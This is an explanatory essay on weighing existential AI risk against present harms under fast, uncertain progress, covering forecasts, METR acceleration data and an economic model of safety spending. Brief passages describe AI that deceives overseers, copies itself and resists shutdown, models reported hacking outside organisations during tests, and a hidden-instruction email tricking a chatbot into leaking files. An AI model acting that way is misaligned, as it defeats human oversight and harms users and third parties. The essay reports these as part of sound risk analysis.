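# Fast, uncertain AI progress and the balance of attention between existential risk and near-term harms

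## The dispute over AI's present harms and its existential risk

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to divide society's limited attention between the possibility that AI will destroy humanity and the harms it already causes. AI is improving quickly, and nobody can say where this will lead. Some conclude that a possible catastrophe deserves more attention than it would if progress were slow. Others conclude that it deserves less, because harms that are already visible should take priority over a danger that nobody can forecast.

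### The terms of the dispute

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers on AI usually have one of two kinds of catastrophe in mind. In the first, people misuse a capable system, for instance to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population, as Veiga noted in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Such a disease would count as existential only if the survivors never recovered. In the second, the system itself escapes human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a machine that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down.

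A *near-term harm* is one that AI systems in use now cause or are about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss or psychological injury. Crawford and Calo, in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), cite a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that a program consulted by judges wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, reported that hackers, very likely from a group backed by the Chinese state, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies.

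*Attention* is the limited public concern, media space, research effort, money and legislative time that a problem receives. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every risk at once. *Priority* is the share of attention that a problem ought to receive, which may differ greatly from the share it gets. A person can object to how much attention a risk gets without denying that the risk exists. For example, staff at AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, write that they take long-term risks seriously but that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) gets outsized attention.

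### Probability, expected value and marginal value

There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe from which to estimate its probability. Such a probability is a *degree of belief*, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident a person is, given their evidence. Someone whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.25 should think $1 a fair price for a ticket that pays $4 if it rains.

People can hold very different degrees of belief about the same thing. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers for the inquiry, and they put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Neither group had large statistical trials to base its figure on.

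*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With seven people aboard, the engineers' figure gives an expected loss of 7 × 1/100 = 0.07 lives per launch, and the managers' figure gives 0.00007. These averages are used to compare choices, and a safer seal is worth a thousand times as much under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. For AI, the same calculation multiplies a disputed probability by billions of lives, so the result depends heavily on which probability is used.

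*Marginal value* is the good that the next unit of money or effort does, not the total importance of a problem. Suppose a first $1 million audit of a court's scoring software spares 50 people a wrongful detention, and a second audit of the same software spares two more. Biased software is still as bad as it was before, but the next $1 million would probably do more good elsewhere. Richards and colleagues apply this idea to the AI dispute when they ask whether extra funding, research and regulation aimed at, for example, AI's effect on labour now matter less than work on existential risk.

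### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

The two concerns are usually called "near-term" and "long-term", which makes the dispute sound like one about timing. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that these terms are used to draw several different distinctions, sometimes within a single definition. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues by time, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by the state of the technology, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

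Prunkl and Whittlestone pulled apart four dimensions: when an impact occurs, how capable the AI behind it is, how certain the impact is, and how extreme it is. All four are matters of degree. They aren't fully independent either, since a researcher who wants to work on the largest impacts will often have to put up with more speculation. Still, plenty of cases refuse to line up:

| Case | When the harm occurs | How capable the AI is | How certain the harm is | How extreme it is |
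|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending scores that wrongly flag black defendants | Now | Existing systems | Documented | Grave for those it hits, far short of existential |
| Lasting inequality that grows out of today's scoring systems | Over decades | Existing systems | Plausible, hard to measure | Large |
| AI models that hack outside organisations during tests | Now | Existing systems | Documented | Small so far |
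| Human extinction within five years | Soon | Well beyond existing systems | In dispute | As extreme as possible |

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field had neglected the inequality case because of the field's vocabulary. A researcher who hears "long-term" and thinks of superintelligence will not ask whether an ordinary algorithm could do irreversible damage. They both placed most of their own work in this area.

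The hacking case dates from July 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. This is a near-term harm by every column of the table, but a modest harm now can also be evidence about a much larger one. Veiga reports the case as an echo of the fear that AI will escape human control, while adding that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

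Extinction from AI within five years would be a "long-term" risk only in the sense that extinction is permanent. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Such a catastrophe would be extreme and is uncertain, but it would come sooner than many of the effects that today's hiring or lending software will have on people's careers.

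The timing of a catastrophe affects which arguments apply. Some people believe we have a stronger obligation to people alive today than to those who will live later, and Prunkl and Whittlestone list this among the moral views that may lie behind different priorities. That view favours working on present harms if the catastrophe is a century away, but favours neither priority if it is five years away, because nearly all the victims are alive now. The speed of AI progress also matters, as Prunkl and Whittlestone observe, because gradual progress would leave time to solve today's problems first, whereas very fast progress would make preparation much more urgent.

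The objection about certainty holds regardless of when superintelligent machines arrive. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects them eventually, but he says he has never seen a careful account of how such a machine would kill every human, even if it wanted to.

### The dispute from 2016 to 2026

The complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from AI's present harms is at least ten years old. In October 2016 Crawford and Calo, who had helped to organise a series of White House workshops on AI, argued in the journal *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. They wrote that there was no agreed method for assessing how such systems affect people over time.

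One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The program had learned from hospital records in which these patients rarely appeared among those who "required further care", because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for far more research of the kind that would catch this error by examining the hospital's practices as well as the code.

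That same autumn the computer scientist Oren Etzioni attacked the idea that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the idea famous in his book *Superintelligence*. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume such AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone use the exchange as an example of two camps talking past each other. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already.

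In 2023 the argument moved from journals into government. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a "global priority" to reduce the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and should treat this danger like those of nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people around the world already feel.

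*Nature* responded in June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called narratives about existential risk fearmongering. They added that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price, a philosopher, thought this reckless. He replied that in risk management, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He took no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but he objected that the editors had dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without anything like the expertise needed to do so. He also saw no reason why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

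Richards and colleagues, also writing in 2023, took a narrower position than the *Nature* editors. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, but rejected the phrase "global priority", which to them meant putting extinction first at the expense of attention to workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decision-making.

The dispute intensified in 2026. In May the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies were distracting the public from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On 8 September, Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote in a post that both were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with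 our lives* (2026), he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, without calling it fake, and said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

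Critics repeated the old objection within days. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe in AI doom will miss real risks, such as economic and social destabilisation. Richard Seymour went further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and called the extinction story a fantasy that advertises the industry's importance and distracts from real damage. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), blamed the public conversation as much as the companies, because it had let the industry set the terms of debate.

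The charge of salesmanship does not fit Coxon well, since he was leaving the industry altogether. Marcus makes a version of the charge that does not depend on motives. He thinks at least some of the companies sincerely believe the warnings, but he argues that each new warning brings in more investment. Over ten years, he says, this has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, which he considers a serious danger in itself. If he is right, extinction talk has added directly to present harms, whether or not it also diverted attention from them.

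### Three questions inside the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One question is how likely and how bad each harm is, which Hubinger's estimate addresses. Richards and colleagues also address it when they argue that AI would need humans until mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making ran without them, which they do not expect in the foreseeable future.

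The size of the risk doesn't determine how much additional work would help. The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has set foot. Prunkl and Whittlestone read this as doubt that anyone can work on the problem productively yet. A person could accept Hubinger's 10% and still share that doubt. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan could mean that more money would achieve little, or that useful work remains unfunded.

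Crawford and Calo, Albergotti and Seymour all say that attention to one harm takes attention from the other. That is a factual claim, but even a firm answer on whether it is true would not settle the priorities. If a catastrophe is likely and more work would help prevent it, some loss of attention to present harms could be justified. If it is very unlikely, or nobody can do anything useful about it, money spent on it is wasted even if it takes no attention from present harms.

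## What is fast and what is uncertain about AI progress

AI systems are improving at an increasing rate, at least on tasks whose results people can check, and the evidence for this became much stronger in autumn 2026. It is far less clear how long the acceleration will last, how dangerous the resulting systems will be, and what anyone can usefully do about them.

### The pace of improvement

One common measure of AI progress is the *time horizon*, devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do various software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon was about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6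 in February 2026.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a record of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that prediction was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the best models now solve nearly every task in the test and few tasks are long enough to find their limits. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

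Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's private data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the project and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

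METR concluded that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) could not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. Its researchers guessed that the use of AI in AI research accounts for about 80% of it.

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. A model's abilities depend on how good its algorithms are and how much compute went into training it, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

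Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling that rate then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so her rough figure for today is ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Such reports may be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

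The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks largely on trust.

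Progress in mathematics is easier for outsiders to see. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to first solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he himself had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

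Todd was also far too cautious about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems with known answers. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He later reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI the most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

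Todd and most other forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Test scores are evidently a poor guide to how soon AI will cause mass job losses.

### When transformative AI will arrive

*Transformative AI* is AI that could drastically change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over its arrival date. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that quoting a single year hides most of what forecasters believe.

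His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. He put the chance at 28% for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

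One newer forecast comes from the eighth round of a standing panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Lee's Korean commentary, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), gives the panel's median date. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that nearly every forecaster defines differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, describes how Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts on 10 November. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports an estimate that Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave on 25 November.

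| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | As Ord reported it in March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028, median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
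| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AI better than top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than the panel's. Some predictions are too vague to compare. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

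The dates of the forecasts also matter, because the panel answered before that autumn's mathematical results and before METR's report, the evidence that did the most to change the AI Futures Project's view. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the project's model that predicted the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

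Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress among them, put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. The new forecast is sensitive to METR's headline figure. If the overall acceleration had been a factor of 1.4, with AI still accounting for 80% of it, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only about 1.3.

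Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. A few years ago his median for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, and he later pushed it back. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One report in November shifted full-time forecasters' dates by about a year, so the next surprise might shift them back.

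Over a longer period, nearly everyone's predicted dates for AGI have moved closer. Within five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord notes that the expected wait shrank by about 30% in that year, but the combined forecast's 80% interval still ran from years to centuries.

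### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI range from near zero to near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Evan Hubinger estimates more than 10% within a decade. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents to Grace's survey gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. Some critics think such numbers are meaningless, an objection discussed later.

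Even people who give the same estimate of the risk can hold different beliefs. One person may put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10% because they think superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does. Another may reach 10% with those two numbers reversed. News that progress has doubled in speed should change the second person's estimate more, because they thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive within the decade but very dangerous if it did.

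Existing systems are less disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded at the time.

To find out why experts disagree so much about future AI systems, Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some respondents see advanced AI as a controllable tool, like other software, that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species, that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

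The differences between professions were large. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people have overstated catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. On the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. A better estimate of when advanced AI will arrive would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about what kind of thing it will be.

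Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. He asked about terms such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In his table, 63% had never heard of that term or knew only the name. (He writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the table.) He concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better.

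That may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only 9% of respondents, about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the same AI safety fellowship.

Field found that 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both, which doesn't fit the usual picture of two hostile camps well. Perhaps these respondents think a few specialists should work on catastrophic risks while everyone else works on more pressing problems.

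### Whether effort helps, and whether a measure might backfire

Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. On their view, more technical research on the current schedule might achieve little, while a pause might achieve a great deal. But AI development has never had a comparable pause, so there is no precedent for estimating how well one would work or how long it would last.

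It can be hard to tell whether a measure would do good or harm, because its effect could depend on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. Ord discusses American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, China will have had little time to replace the chips it could not buy. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead of the United States.

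Publishing evidence of danger poses a similar problem. Disclosing more of METR's findings would have let outsiders judge for themselves how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But if the company is right about the redacted material, disclosing it would also have helped competitors catch up, which would have sped up the race.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

A risk is *calculable* when people know the possible outcomes and have good grounds for the probability of each. In METR's test, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about five hours. A firm that gives it 100 similar tasks should expect about 50 failures, and can work out whether it is worth paying someone to catch them.

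*Ambiguity* means having a range of admissible probabilities rather than a single one. Suppose a minister trusts the AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% for the probability that expert-beating AI arrives before 2028, and has no reason to prefer any number within it. The minister can then say only that a ticket paying $100 if such AI arrives before then is worth between $35 and $65.

Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. For example, Yampolskiy puts the existential risk from AI at 99%, and LeCun puts it at zero. Neither has any reason to accept the midpoint of about 50%, because it doesn't follow from either's account of how AI works.

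Forecasts of dates can have the same problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that people strongly disagree about how much the growth in time horizons will itself speed up, and that the answer can change the predicted date enormously. They also did not know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. When METR's results contradicted their model three months later, they looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

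*Unawareness* concerns outcomes that nobody has thought of, so nobody can assign them even a range of probabilities. Examples can only come from the past. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did not exist at the start of 2017. Someone listing AI's dangers then could hardly have included an email with hidden instructions that trick a chatbot into handing over its user's private files. A list drawn up today for 2035 will presumably have similar gaps, among both everyday and catastrophic harms.

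### Why uncertainty supports both urgency and patience

People often cite uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive as a reason to delay action or as a reason to hurry. A simple calculation shows how it can be both. Suppose the time until arrival follows a *lognormal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This time is never negative, but it can be very long. The distribution is determined by its median and its spread, which is measured by σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm.

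Set the median at 12 years, which matches Ord's 2038. To find the chance of arrival within 3 years, take the natural logarithm of 3/12, which is −1.39, and divide it by σ. With σ = 0.5 the result is −2.77, and a bell curve has only about 0.3% of its area below that point. With σ = 1.1 the result is −1.26, and about 10% lies below it. The same method gives the other figures:

| σ | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 12 years | Chance after 40 years |
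|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 to 23 years | 0.3% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 4 to 33 years | 4% | 50% | 7% |
| 1.1 | 3 to 49 years | 10% | 50% | 14% |

Every row has a median of 2038, so giving only that date would leave out large differences between the rows. A very early arrival is more than 30 times as likely in the bottom row as in the top row, and a very late one is about 17 times as likely. The bottom row is also quite close to Ord's view. It gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, and he says about 1 in 5. He allows even more for long waits, since his interval extends to 100 years.

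A 10% chance within three years is a strong reason to have emergency plans ready now, and Ord advises governments to hedge against early arrival. The chance of a long wait also justifies slower work. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book on these risks, because a book takes about five years to have much influence, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. By his figures, there is a 4 in 5 chance that such a book would appear in time to matter.

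Greater uncertainty can also make early arrival less likely. Suppose someone's median is only two years, closer to the AI Futures Project's latest view. Widening σ from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers the chance of arrival within three years from 79% to 64%, and raises the chance of a wait of more than ten years from almost nothing to 7%. For people who already expect transformative AI very soon, being less sure is mainly a reason to put more into work whose benefits come later.

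A long wait for transformative AI also strengthens the case for work on near-term harms. If it is more than 40 years away, a person starting a career today could spend all of it subject to ordinary hiring, lending and scoring software, and correcting a flaw now could spare people decades of unfair decisions.

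## How uncertainty changes expected value

For anyone willing to put probabilities on a catastrophe, expected value depends on the average of the probabilities they consider possible. Being unsure how dangerous AI is therefore does not by itself make existential risk more or less important. Uncertainty matters when it shifts that average or changes how much good a given effort would do. Some economists and philosophers argue that uncertainty raises the priority of existential risk and others argue that it lowers it, and most of their arguments include numbers that readers can check.

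### Averaging rival estimates

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. An official who is sure its probability is 2% expects 0.02 × 8 billion = 160 million deaths. A second official thinks 1% and 3% are equally likely, so she averages 80 million and 240 million and also gets 160 million. She would get the same result if she thought 0% and 4% were equally likely. Expected value is *linear* in probability. Each extra percentage point adds 80 million deaths, so a high guess and an equally distant low guess cancel out.

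Uncertainty raises the average when someone's best guess is close to zero, because the true risk can be far above that guess but only slightly below it. Take a person who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1% but gives a 10% chance to its being 20%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%. That is about 21 times the figure this person thinks most likely, and nearly all of it comes from a view they think is probably wrong. Uncertainty lowers the average when the best guess is close to 100%. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%, but gives a 10% chance to the risk being 20%, should have an average of about 91%.

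The result is very sensitive to the weight given to the alarming view. Lowering that weight from 10% to 5% cuts the average from 2.09% to about 1.1%, and few people could say whether their confidence in such a view is 5% or 10%.

The average risk is also a poor guide to how much work on the risk would reduce it, because the work may be least effective when the risk is highest. For example, a programme might remove a tenth of the risk if the risk is 0.1%, but only a hundredth if it is 20%. If those two cases have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the expected reduction is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk by the programme's average effectiveness would give 0.19 points, more than six times too much.

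### A model of how much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by Stanford economist Jones (2025), combines these pieces in a simple economic model. Its main calculation gives no weight to future generations. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk of dying.

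In the model, people spend part of their income on safety for some years, ten in the baseline. At the end of that period AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the survivors live out their lives. The risk depends on spending, x, as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove at most, and α is how quickly spending removes it. The baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, so half a percentage point of risk remains however much anyone spends. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

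The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is approximately:

s ≈ φδ₀V − 1/(ξT)

V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. T is the number of years until the danger, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. The first term is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk. The second is a deduction that grows as spending becomes less effective. With V at about 120, the baseline gives (0.5 × 0.01 × 120) − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, or 40% of GDP. The approximation is inaccurate for a share that large, and the exact answer is 15.8%. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the formula gives 10% and the exact answer is 8.3%.

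Jones also varies the date, and the best share falls from 16.9% if the danger is five years away to 10.2% if it is 20 years away. The best share is zero when the risk is low and spending does little. As a rule of thumb, this happens when ξT multiplied by φδ₀V is less than 1. In the baseline, the product is 5 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.3 if the initial risk were cut to 0.1%, or to 0.6 if money were five times less effective, so either change would reduce the best share to zero.

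Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. Each run finds the best share for someone who already knows the risk and how well spending works, but a government has to choose before it knows either. The average is therefore not the optimal level of spending, although Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, presents it that way.

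Suppose the initial risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. A government that knew the risk would spend nothing in the first case and, by Jones's results, 23.2% of GDP in the second, for an average of 11.6%. If it didn't know, it would face an average risk of 1%, and because expected value is linear in the risk, its best choice would be the baseline's 15.8%. Solving the same equation once for a single share, across all the ranges in the simulation, gives between 10% and 11% instead of 8.1%.

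All these percentages have a more basic problem, which is that the model's equation includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. In the baseline, spending that much lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. The spending costs more than three times what it is worth, yet the model puts the best amount at over a year and a half of GDP.

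Counting the cost of every year, and leaving all the other assumptions alone, changes the results a great deal:

| Years until the danger | Jones's share, 1% risk | Corrected share, 1% risk | Corrected share, 5% risk | Corrected share, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% | 0% | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 0% | 1.5% | 6% |

At a 1% risk, even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns only about 40 cents in the ten-year case. Averaging over the ranges in the simulation raises that only to about 50 cents, still less than the dollar spent. Very large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than the 1% Jones calls conservative. Many researchers think it is higher. The median answer in Grace's survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

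The date of the danger also matters much more after the correction. At a 10% risk, the best annual share is nearly five times as high if the danger is five years away as if it is 20 years away. This supports the view that fast progress makes existential risk more urgent, but the model assumes that money spent in a hurry works as well as money spent slowly, which may not be true of safety research.

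A smaller programme is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP. That comes to $1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million a life, the programme would have to save 100,000 American lives on average to justify that cost, which means lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Under the model's baseline assumptions, that money would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points, so the programme is worth its cost only if early spending on safety is at least three times as effective as the model assumes. It may well be, but that doesn't follow from the model.

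Safety spending may also be hard to separate from AI development. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is developed. Lashkari also asks how the amount we should spend would change if people dislike unknown probabilities, which is a separate question from averaging them.

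If safety means slower development, people lose some of AI's benefits, and an expected value estimate should count that loss. Jones (2024) examined this trade-off by imagining an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People for whom extra wealth loses its value fairly quickly would accept a risk of at most 2%. If the same AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25%, because dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad to someone who cares only about surviving.

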